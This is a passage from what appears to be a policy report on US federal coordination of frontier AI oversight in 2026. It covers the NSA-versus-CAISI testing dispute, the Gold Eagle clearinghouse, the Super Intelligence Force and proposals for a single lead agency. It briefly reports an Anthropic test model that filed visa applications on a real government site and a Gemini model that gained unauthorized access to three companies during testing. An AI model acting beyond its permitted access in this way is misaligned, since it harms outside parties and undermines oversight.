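It is also unclear who leads on the benchmark. The order lists Treasury first. The Congressional Research Service, which lists the lead agency first for each task, puts the NSA first for the benchmark and omits Treasury, though it puts Treasury first for the voluntary framework. It may have been thinking of who would do the technical work. If the benchmark were late, a committee chair would have at least two plausible people to ask why, and each could say the other was responsible. If the three departments disagree about the framework, the order gives them no way to settle it except taking the matter to the president.

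### Deadlines and secrecy

The White House launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14, twelve days after the deadline. It collects findings about software flaws from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs, but it cannot order a company to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The launch brought together AI developers and providers of essential services, as Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports. The administration did not say which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs.

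Six weeks after the order made Treasury the lead, nobody outside the government could tell whether Treasury was running the clearinghouse. Horizon lists several candidates within the department: the office that coordinates its own use of AI, the office that handles cybersecurity for the financial sector, and the chief information officer. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises about Gold Eagle were overblown, but that it could help organizations decide which flaws to fix first. That would be useful to a hospital with two technicians and several hundred unpatched flaws, which mostly needs to know where to start.

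The Congressional Research Service warned in July that storing sensitive model details and data on cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026) reports that by December hackers had breached a Treasury system, and bank regulators were assuring the House Financial Services Committee that they were "vigilant". Nothing indicates that the breach touched Gold Eagle, which Treasury leads, but Gold Eagle's list of unfixed flaws is a very attractive target for hackers.

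It is harder to say whether CISA met its deadline. The order directed the agency to issue directives and guidance "as appropriate" but did not specify how many would be enough. An official could argue that CISA completed the task by citing its 2026 directive, which sets a three-day limit for the most dangerous flaws.

The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an unnamed official said it was complete by August 1 but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which outsiders had expected to read. The official replied that being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes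 that the order does not require publication. The order also does not require any report to Congress.

On August 4, officials went through the framework with invited companies. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, according to Axios, so some of the participants have been relying on memory. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on an earlier draft. Semafor noted on the day of the meeting that a company without an invitation might have to decide whether to join a program whose terms it had not seen. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

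Leaks have revealed two limits of the framework. It has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their advanced models cause before release, a gap that became embarrassing after a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Many of the best of these are Chinese, and the leads named in the order have no evident responsibility for testing them, a job that CAISI had under the 2025 action plan. The omission is understandable, because a scheme that depends on developers' cooperation was never likely to reach Chinese laboratories, as a lobbyist observed in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

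Three months after the order, it was still unclear whether any company had handed over a model under the framework. On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to frontier developers. Defense One noted that he did not say which companies were involved or whether any had shared an unreleased model. "Access" can mean anything from using a company's ordinary service to running the model on a classified network.

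### The agency that acted without being a lead

Commerce took the most drastic step of the summer, although the order mentions it only as a party to consult. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public. Brennan Center (2026) called the ban on foreign users "chaotic". Because of Commerce's decision, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, one of the most capable models, which the agency was supposed to judge. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

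Commerce did nothing irregular by going ahead without the leads, because the order does not change any agency's legal authority and Commerce's authority over exports comes from statute. A lead under an executive order is responsible for the tasks in the order, but another agency can easily settle the same question first by using its own powers.

OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying the government had requested this. Approval for a broad release came in early July, weeks before the voluntary framework existed. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the program voluntary in name only, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner wrote both this article and the October one, so together they represent one critic's view. The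 Center is a liberal think tank critical of this administration, though it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

"Licensing" overstates the law, since the order expressly rules out any mandatory license and no company has needed one since. But the word seems a fair description of how a developer would have felt in late June. OpenAI had planned an open launch and changed its plans when the government asked. There is no public record of which agency asked. If it was one of the three lead agencies, the framework was in effect operating before anyone had written it. If it was Commerce or someone in the White House, the leads may not have mattered much.

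### The NSA or CAISI

The largest dispute over the order is whether an intelligence agency or a civilian one should judge the most capable models. Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that by May officials were planning for the NSA to handle classified testing. Around the same time, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, CAISI announced new testing agreements with developers, then had to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order. The final text does not name CAISI and includes it only as part of NIST, which the leads must consult.

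A week after the signing, news came that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, described a fight inside the White House over two separate questions, who reviews models and how much of the work the public sees.

The NSA's expertise is a strong argument for making it the lead agency when the risk is hacking. Its staff break into foreign networks and defend classified ones, so they can tell whether a model's attack is new and whether it would work against a defended system. According to reporting cited by Defense One, the agency already uses Mythos to test the defenses of military networks and to look for weaknesses in networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. CAISI can't match that expertise. ABC News' *Staff at the US center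 for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Its director lasted only days in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

CAISI's advantage is that it has come to know the models and their developers through its testing agreements, and that its work covers more than hacking. Horizon reports that the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* describes CAISI's weaknesses as ones Congress could fix: the center isn't established in statute, it has too little money, and federal pay is capped at about $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers. The institute is close to Trump's movement, so support for a stronger CAISI does not come only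 from his opponents.

Secrecy is the better argument for the NSA. A good test of hacking ability may contain working attacks or reveal which methods the government relies on. If the tests were public, developers could also train their models to do well or badly on them, which would make the scores less informative. Budd accepts much of this. In his letter, he praises the NSA's expertise and agrees that foreign theft and sabotage are real dangers. But he asks the White House to let CAISI keep testing alongside the NSA and publish what it can, because companies and researchers use the results. He cites CAISI's work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in which CAISI found security weaknesses that an American business would want to know about before installing the model.

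Secrecy also creates problems for the developers the framework is meant to attract. Most of their engineers have no security clearance, so they can't study the benchmark used to test their model. A smaller company may not know that it is near the threshold until the government tells it.

OpenAI and others in the industry have argued for a civilian evaluator, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This is partly self-interest, since a small office that depends on companies' goodwill is a more comfortable examiner than a spy agency. But they also have reason to worry about the NSA, which exploits software flaws as well as fixing them and wants capable models for its own operations. Kosiba followed the remark about wanting all the models with "we're going to take advantage of that." A developer that lends a model for a safety test would want to be sure that the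 agency was not also trying it out as a weapon. The order requires the framework to contain rules on use and nondisclosure, but outsiders cannot read them to judge whether they settle the matter.

The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, which was fighting Anthropic in court while the NSA was taking on the power to designate Anthropic's models. This has been less of a problem than it might seem. Anthropic and the NSA reached their own arrangement, and the agency has used Mythos throughout most of the dispute. Evidently a developer can distrust the Pentagon's leadership and still work with the NSA's technical staff. A company with less to offer the government might not get the same treatment.

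Public accountability was the clearest argument for CAISI in June, but a much weaker one by November. By then the administration had renamed the center CAISSI, to include "Super Intelligence", and it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the work. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money, which is possible, since it had little of either. The federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept what AI produces in high-stakes matters on institutional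 faith alone. Outsiders currently have little except such faith on which to judge the center's tests.

CAISI was never fully open either. The Congressional Research Service points out that its early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. So moving evaluation to a civilian agency would not, by itself, get anything published. Congress could do more by requiring either agency to publish its evaluations, with a classified annex for the dangerous parts.

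Budd's division of labor seems the most sensible of those proposed. The NSA would run the classified hacking tests and decide which models are covered, while CAISI would do the rest of the testing, deal with companies and publish. Its weakness is that it depends entirely on CAISI surviving in more than name. Budd addressed his letter to the National Cyber Director and the head of OSTP, both coordinators, and copied the secretaries of Commerce and Treasury, among others. He apparently did not know who had given CAISI the instruction, or at least who could withdraw it.

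The role of contact for outsiders may be moving again. In October Trump announced that the new Super Intelligence Force would coordinate the government's engagement with AI firms and infrastructure operators. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) notes that the plan did not mention CISA, which had done much of that work for years and is a lead agency under the order.

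### A model that raises biological risk

Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it is mediocre at hacking but can guide someone with modest training through the hardest steps of making a dangerous virus. The company hasn't released the model and wants to act responsibly, so it looks up whom to tell.

Executive Order 14409 is of little use for a model that poses a biological risk but is mediocre at hacking. The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities", so the model would fall below the threshold for a covered frontier model, and the framework for early access would not apply. If the model were also an excellent hacker, it would qualify, but only because of its cyber capabilities. The three departments in charge would then act through Treasury officials, the NSA and CISA, which are not where the government's biologists work.

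The company would probably call CAISI, with which it may already have an agreement. Horizon says CAISI has a mandate to lead evaluations of biological capabilities. CAISI could run its own tests, but for a serious answer it would need specialists with access to classified information about weapons. These specialists work at the nuclear weapons laboratories of the Energy Department, which the order doesn't mention. NSPM-11 gives Energy several AI tasks, including a "test range" for national security uses, but does not put the department in charge of biological risk from commercial models.

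In mid-2025, when CAISI's future was also in doubt, Michael Kratsios, who runs OSTP, suggested that other agencies could evaluate whether AI helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He named the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Any of them might do it well, but no public directive has chosen among them in the 18 months since, so his suggestion doesn't settle which one the company should call.

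Of the four jobs, then, the government has the expertise covered, and the company has a fairly obvious contact as long as CAISI is responding. But nobody in government has to deliver a judgment by a given date, and nobody has the power to decide what that judgment is. The lack of a decision-maker is the more serious gap, and it matters more here than it would in cyber. Anthropic could hold Mythos back for a few months while companies repaired their systems. The human body has no equivalent repair, and a vaccine takes far longer, if one is possible. Most of the protection has to come from the model itself, through safeguards or a decision not to release it, so somebody has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

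Officials can act without a designated lead agency. Mythos had none, and Bessent and Powell still warned the banks on the day of the announcement. A sufficiently frightening result from a weapons laboratory would also reach the president quickly. But the banks already had a department that looked after them and a secretary who took an interest. A biological threat would fall partly to health officials, who have had little to do with frontier models, and the laboratory's findings would be more open to dispute. A computer can check within minutes whether an attack on a piece of software works, while finding out whether a model really helps a novice in a laboratory takes people, equipment and weeks of work. Experts already disagree about how much such help matters. With no official responsible for the final call, the company could easily lose patience before the dispute was settled.

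The president could fix most of this with one paragraph that extends the framework to biological capabilities, puts Energy in charge of testing and CAISI in charge of dealing with companies, and names one official to decide by a deadline. The NSA Director would be an odd choice because his agency's advantage is in computers. The Energy Secretary or the National Security Advisor would make more sense. Until the president acts, the nearest thing to a decision would probably be another set of export controls from Commerce. Those controls are written to keep technology from foreigners, but the person the company is worried about might be an American.

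## Working groups and task forces

In October 2026 the White House took up AI's biological risks. A new task force asked a panel of advisers for a report, but the White House did not put an agency in charge of the risks. Governments often respond this way to a problem that several agencies share. A working group is a standing or temporary body of officials from several agencies. It has a common task but usually no powers of its own, so what its members agree on happens only if their departments use the powers they already have.

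One advantage of working groups and task forces over a White House order is that their members get to know each other. An NSA analyst who has worked with the same Treasury official for six months can call that official about a strange result before anyone has cleared a memo.

### The parts of a group

Seven parts of a working group or task force largely determine how much it can do. For example, a group could be set up to judge whether a new AI model would help someone make a dangerous virus, a job that nobody in government clearly holds.

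The group's charter would set its task and limits. If the charter defines the task only as "AI and biology", members could argue for months over whether they may look at unreleased models. They could start work sooner if it requires a yes or no on every model that a developer submits. The chair calls meetings and sets the agenda, so a group chaired by the Energy Department would probably spend its time on laboratory tests, and one chaired by Commerce on relations with companies. Members bring their agencies' powers and knowledge, but what they can contribute also depends on their rank. A deputy secretary can commit a department on the spot but won't read a 90-page test report, while a specialist will read the report but needs permission to make commitments.

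Announcements of working groups and task forces tend not to say who will staff them. Members have other jobs, so staff have to collect the data and write the drafts. If a group has no staff of its own, the agency that lends people has the most influence over the text. The product is what the group must deliver, such as a report, a plan or a decision, and the deadline is the date the product is due. The sunset is the date the group ends unless someone renews it. Without a sunset, a group can meet its deadline and then continue for years with little to do. But a sunset makes it hard to keep good people in the last months, and it can end a group just when its members have learned the subject.

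### Standing committees, task forces and groups with companies

A standing committee has no end date and does routine work. One example is the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for classified and military computer systems. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) traces it to a 1990 directive. Every president since has kept it, probably because those systems always need rules. A temporary task force takes on one question, usually with more senior people, and reports within months. It gets more attention than a standing committee, but others have to carry out its recommendations after it disbands.

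Congress can also create a group by statute, as it did with the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee. A president can't abolish such a group without Congress, but administration officials can let it sit idle by sending junior staff or rarely meeting.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires a group that includes companies or other outsiders and gives the government collective advice to have a public charter, a balanced membership and open meetings, with exceptions for matters such as classified information. Such a group normally ends after two years unless it is renewed. Groups made up only of federal officials are exempt. The law also doesn't usually cover exchanges of facts, so an agency can trade lists of software flaws with a dozen companies in private. It would probably apply if the same companies started recommending policy as a group.

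### Four groups compared

The table lists four groups that have coordinated federal AI work since 2021. Congress created the first, and President Biden created the second in NSM-25, his 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. The other two are Gold Eagle, the exchange for software flaws that the White House launched in July 2026, and the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4.

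| Part | Interagency committee (National AI Initiative Act of 2020) | AI National Security Coordination Group | Gold Eagle | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | The statute | NSM-25 | Executive Order 14409; no separate charter is public | A charter that the Force adopted on October 15, 2026 |
| Chair | OSTP's director, with a co-chair that rotates yearly among Commerce, Energy and the National Science Foundation | The chief AI officers of the Defense Department and the DNI's office | Treasury is the lead agency; no named chair | DNI Jay Clayton |
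| Members | Agencies that OSTP and the agency heads agree on | Chief AI officers of the main security departments and intelligence agencies | Treasury, Defense, Homeland Security, AI developers, infrastructure companies | Three vice chairs; the full list is not public |
| Staff | An office in OSTP that the same law created | Technical staff from the member agencies | Existing agency resources | Not public |
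| Product | A strategic plan, a coordinated budget and a yearly report to Congress | Common practices for AI in national security systems | Ranked software flaws and coordinated repairs | A report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role |
| Deadline | Two years for the plan, then an update at least every three | 45 days to form | 30 days to launch; the work is continuous | 120 days |
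| Sunset | January 2031, with the rest of the initiative | None; its legal basis ended in June 2026 | None announced | Not public |

The 2020 law has the most complete design, with a committee that has a chair, a supporting office, a product and a duty to Congress. Congress passed the law as part of the annual defense bill, overriding Trump's veto on January 1, 2021. OSTP gave the job to the Select Committee on AI, which the first Trump administration had set up in 2018. The committee deals mainly with research. It can stop the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation from funding the same work twice, but it has no particular role when a company reports that its model can break into banks.

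NSM-25's group, made up of chief AI officers, was much closer to the security problem. These officers oversee how their agencies use AI, so they know where the practical problems are. For example, if the NSA has spent months checking that a commercial model is safe to run on a classified network, the CIA would like to use that work instead of repeating it. Biden wanted the group to find ways to harmonize the rules under which agencies buy, approve, use and test AI, but the memorandum required it only to "consider" them. Most chief AI officers also can't change their department's rules without asking someone more senior.

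The group also had bad timing, because Biden signed the memorandum calling for it on October 24, 2024, less than three months before Trump took office. Its members had until December 8 to form the group and until January 22, 2025, two days into Trump's term, to set up a second committee, on hiring AI experts. Trump did not rescind the memorandum until June 2026, so the group kept its legal basis for about 17 months under a president who had little interest in it. Whether it met in that time is not public.

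Gold Eagle differs from both because companies do part of the work. According to the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), open-source software partners and infrastructure companies helped build the system, which had begun receiving reports of software flaws by the launch. One aim is to keep several organizations from scanning the same code. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the arrangement includes developers of open-source AI models but did not name them. Nvidia, Meta and the startup Reflection offer such models in the United States.

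Gold Eagle can manage without some of the parts in the table because its results are easy to check. A flaw either has a patch or it doesn't, and participating companies can see whether the warnings they get are useful. The lack of a chair matters more because someone has to decide when two companies disagree about whose software to fix first. The launch announcement quoted three cabinet secretaries and Cairncross but didn't identify who would make that decision.

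### How the Super Intelligence Force began

On September 29, 2026, Trump and AI executives released a voluntary safety accord, and Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Five days later, he announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media. The force seems to have replaced the board, although he named only four leaders.

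The others besides Clayton are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal civilian workforce. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), an Associated Press story. Trump said the group would coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

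These officials are an unusual group for the job, but each has something to contribute. Clayton had become intelligence director only that summer. Under NSPM-11, the June memorandum, his office and others already had to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, as GovExec (2026) reported. But the post gives him no authority over the Commerce Department or a private developer. Ferguson's agency can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices and has long treated some broken public promises as deception, so it could give a voluntary safety pledge some legal force. Kupor's office has to find the experts. According to Horizon, the office received two tasks in June, to expand cybersecurity hiring through a program called Tech Force and to create a reserve of vetted outside AI specialists.

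Curi wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) that the Force has a "daunting mandate" to reconcile fiercely divided factions in the Cabinet. Its four leaders do not include Treasury Secretary Bessent and Cairncross, who had clashed over AI in the spring, or Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. This could help, since a chair who wasn't part of the quarrel is easier to accept as a mediator. But the leaders are less neutral than they look on who should test models. The NSA belongs to both the intelligence community that Clayton heads and the department where Michael works, while none of the four comes from CISA or from the Commerce center that also tests models.

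The Force's chair reports directly to Wiles, an advantage the National Cyber Director lacked when Trump pulled the May order. Horizon describes Wiles as a central figure in the response to Mythos who reportedly pushed for the voluntary approach that the June order took. The chair can probably get a decision through her, but he can't stop others from appealing to the president afterward.

### The charter and the 120 days

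The Wall Street Journal described the charter the day before Trump's announcement. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to determine the federal government's responsibility, according to the Journal's account, as summarized in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Its task also includes preventing "overregulation", according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle.

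The group has to work out how much the government should do and also make sure it doesn't do too much, so part of its answer is settled before it starts. The public accounts of its charter do not mention a matching duty to prevent too little regulation. Supporters would reply, fairly, that every rule has costs and that someone ought to count them.

Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) that the Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and formally adopted the charter, which set the start date for the report's deadline. The report is therefore due around February 12, 2027. The members also agreed to commission a separate study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (both civilian and military or harmful),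 and "model control and accountability".

The choice of PCAST deserves some suspicion. It has up to 24 members from industry, academia and government, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). One of its co-chairs, David Sacks, reportedly talked Trump out of signing the May order. Its members include the investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to Horizon's June account. These people know the industry well, and some stand to gain or lose a great deal from the study's conclusions. But PCAST comes under the 1972 law on advisory committees, so it generally has to hold its full meetings in public, and outsiders may see more of this study than of the Force's own discussions.

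At its first meeting, the task force assigned work but produced no new laws or rules. Clayton and Cairncross were to run a working group on the September accord, and Michael was to build a system for AI developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force therefore had its own working group within its first day, which is normal because four senior officials can't negotiate the details of audits with six companies themselves.

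### From threats to leniency

The Force's first case concerned a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a government form. Anthropic disclosed in October that the model had found the real form on a State Department website when the practice copy failed to load. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks the government's response may matter more than the applications.

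That response began with a threat from the Force, which said developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. Its leaders warned that late notice and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", but did not specify a penalty. Days after the accord, the FTC had also indicated that it might sue AI companies over product safety.

By November the Force had changed its approach. At a closed White House meeting on November 12, its officials urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report serious incidents for at least the next 12 months. They argued that the usual grounds for taking action after a cyber incident might be out of date and could discourage companies from sharing information. This account comes from an official who asked for anonymity, cited in 金融界's Chinese news report *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026).

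The change is defensible because, if a company expects a lawsuit whenever it reports that a model has misbehaved, its lawyers will define "incident" as narrowly as they can. American aviation regulators have accepted this reasoning since the 1970s. Under their reporting program, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but the program excludes accidents and crimes. An AI program would need similar exclusions. Otherwise, a developer could be careless for a year and protect itself with a well-timed report. It is not publicly known whether the Force proposed any exclusions.

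The Force also had to ask agencies for immunity because it can't grant it itself. Ferguson can take the advice back to the FTC. Other regulators can decline it, and no federal official can waive a state's claims or a private citizen's lawsuit. Only Congress could do that. It did something similar in a 2015 law that protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share data on cyber threats.

Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* lists a wider group of attendees in November: Clayton, Michael, Ferguson, Kupor, Lutnick, Cairncross and OSTP director Michael Kratsios. They discussed pre-release model testing, which the NSA and the Commerce center carry out under the June order. The Force therefore seems to be involving the coordinators and at least some of the agencies whose powers it needs, even though Trump did not name them as leaders.

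On December 3 the Force met the companies that had signed the accord and agreed on dates for four of its goals. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. The dates for control standards and for reviews by company boards fall in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

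Auditors, internal controls and board reviews are standard tools of financial regulation, and Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. In finance, auditors check a company's books against existing accounting rules, and a company that skips the audit breaks the law. Under the accord, the auditors are due before the control standards, and the commitments are not legally binding, though Trump has called the accord "morally binding". The dates still matter because anyone can check on January 1 whether the six companies have named an auditor.

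*The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that Clayton has had mostly positive reviews in Washington and that the Force has concentrated on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Gold was writing two weeks after the announcement, when the Force had held one formal meeting. Since then it has been busier than many task forces, with three known meetings in under two months and at least one useful change of mind. However, most of its output has been requests to companies and agencies.

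### CISA's absence

The Force and CISA both work with AI companies and infrastructure operators, but the plan for the Force did not mention CISA, as Geller pointed out in October. According to Horizon, a CISA initiative works with leading AI companies on cyber defense, and a center within the agency leads assessments of AI risk to critical infrastructure.

Trump's announcement gave no reason for the omission. The agency was short of staff and had only an acting director in mid-2026, so it may have had nobody of the right rank to send. Another possible reason is that Cairncross could speak for civilian cyber defense, which his office exists to coordinate.

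The day after the Force's first meeting, CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train AI models. This suggests that the White House had not shut CISA out of the work itself. But in November it was Kupor and Cairncross who briefed the Force on protecting government systems from AI-powered attacks. Neither has CISA's power to give civilian agencies binding orders on cyber defense.

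Suppose a developer reports through Michael's new system that one of its models has found and used a flaw in software that controls water pumps. The warning goes to the Pentagon, which has no regular dealings with most water utilities. CISA does, but it would have to get the warning from the Pentagon, check it and pass it on. The delay might be an hour if the two agencies have arranged this in advance, but it could be days if they haven't. The critics are right about this risk, but giving CISA a seat in the top-level group is only one way to fix it. A written agreement on which agency forwards which warnings, and to whom, would probably help more.

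### The Force against GAO's leading practices

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, lists eight leading practices for collaboration between agencies. The current version, from May 2023, updates a 2012 list. For the 2012 list, GAO reviewed academic studies, interviewed 13 academics and practitioners, and analyzed 45 of its own earlier reports on a broad range of federal programs.

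This is good evidence of what experienced people think goes wrong in groups, but weaker evidence that following the list makes a group succeed, because GAO did not compare groups that used the practices with similar groups that didn't. Congress also tends to ask GAO to review troubled programs, so the list may explain failures better than it predicts successes. It still works well as a set of questions to ask about the Force.

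| GAO practice | Public record | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Define common outcomes | A report on risks, opportunities and the government's role | What the Force wants to have changed a year later |
| Ensure accountability | The Force answers to Trump and Wiles; companies have dates for four goals | How anyone tracks what the agencies do; whether Congress will get the report |
| Bridge organizational cultures | A September order gives agencies a common term, "Super Intelligence" | Whether they agree on what counts as an incident |
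| Identify and sustain leadership | One chair and three vice chairs | Who takes over the work after the report |
| Clarify roles and responsibilities | Michael has incident reporting; Clayton and Cairncross have the accord | How the leaders settle a disagreement; how they share work with the lead agencies under Executive Order 14409 |
| Include relevant participants | Commerce, OSTP and the National Cyber Director attended in November; CISA is not a named leader | The full membership; any role for Energy or health officials |
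| Leverage resources and information | PCAST is to supply the risk study | Staff, budget and access to the classified tests of models |
| Develop and update written guidance | A charter exists | Its full terms; any written agreements between agencies |

The Force does best on leadership, where many interagency groups do badly. It has a single, clearly identified chair who has the president's attention. It has also made a decent start on defining roles.

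Some gaps in the right-hand column are more serious than others. The task force will exist for four months, so it can borrow staff and manage without much of a budget, but it needs a way to settle disagreements because it has to reconcile departments that have been in dispute since the spring. The National Security Council's committees have a rule for this. If the Force has one, public accounts of its charter don't mention it.

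The other serious gap is in who takes part. Biosecurity is one of the PCAST study's three subjects, but none of the officials known to have attended comes from a health agency or from the Energy Department, which runs the weapons laboratories. PCAST can consult such officials for the study but can't commit their departments to act on the findings.

Some of the work will need to continue after February. Developers will still have incidents, and someone will have to respond when they report them. The accord's auditors will have barely started. If the Force ends when it delivers its report, Michael could keep the reporting system at the Pentagon, or the president could move it to CISA, which already receives companies' reports of cyberattacks. Either option would require an instruction, staff and probably money, and the charter, as publicly described, doesn't provide for any of these.

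## Should one body be in charge?

Whoever takes over from the Super Intelligence Force after its February 2027 report will probably have to do without two of the people who coordinated this work in 2026. By late November, Susie Wiles, to whom the Force reported, was no longer White House chief of staff, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was leaving. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, writes that the new chief of staff, Stephen Miller, reportedly pushed for the change because he thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director.

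Turnover like this is a good reason to give the job to one body by law. Whether that would help depends on the kind of body and on what Congress lets it decide.

### Three designs

Suppose a developer finds that its new model is excellent at hacking and good at guiding people through growing dangerous viruses. Here is how the government might handle it under each design.

- **A single lead with statutory authority.** Congress picks one official, such as the Commerce Secretary, and gives that official the legal power to choose the tests, call on other agencies' experts and decide when they disagree. The company makes one phone call.
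- **Several leads under a White House coordinator.** The NSA judges the hacking and the Energy Department judges the virology, while a White House office keeps both on schedule. If one agency is satisfied and the other isn't, the coordinator takes the dispute to the president. The United States has roughly this system now, except that nobody leads on biology.
- **A new agency or a statutory interagency body.** A new agency would have its own experts and powers. An interagency body would leave both where they are but oblige its members to reach a joint decision.

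The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks, is a working example of a statutory interagency body. Treasury chairs it and picks another agency with relevant knowledge to help lead each case. The law allows 45 days for a review and normally another 45 for an investigation. If the members can't resolve their concerns, the president has 15 days to decide. A committee on frontier models could work similarly, with developers submitting their models for review as companies now submit mergers.

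### The argument for a single lead

The case for a single lead has four premises:

1. The risks are linked, so separate agencies each see only part of the problem.
2. Agencies that work separately duplicate each other's work or leave gaps.
3. Coordinators who lack authority fail to fix this.
4. A lead with statutory authority would do better.

For a developer, the risks are linked. Someone who steals a model gets both its hacking and its biology capabilities, and a trick that gets past its safeguards in one area may well work in the other. Some incidents also fit two categories. In September 2026, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had gained unauthorized access to three companies during testing, which could be called a cyber incident or a loss of control (discussed in Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026, *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*).

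The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a bill, already groups the risks together under the term "catastrophic risk." It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model could do so by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

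The link is much weaker for work that doesn't involve the developer. Repairing a bank's software, making a vaccine and watching Chinese laboratories require different people, laws and budgets, and putting one official over all three wouldn't make any of them easier. So the premise supports having one body judge models and deal with developers, but gives little reason for that body to run the country's defenses as well.

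A single definition can also leave out some risks. In Obernolte and Trahan's draft, a cyberattack counts toward catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a bank in which a criminal directs the model step by step seems to fall outside that definition, although such attacks were a large part of the worry about Claude Mythos Preview. A single lead body would still need other agencies to handle risks outside its legal remit.

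The evidence of gaps is stronger than the evidence of duplication. For example, no official has to decide whether a model's biological risk is acceptable. The America First Policy Institute points to another gap, in the response to Chinese companies that clone American models through distillation. The intelligence agencies have the authority to monitor these companies and disrupt their operations, but they lack a clear motive and don't often talk to the developers. The president could close either gap by naming a lead for that one task.

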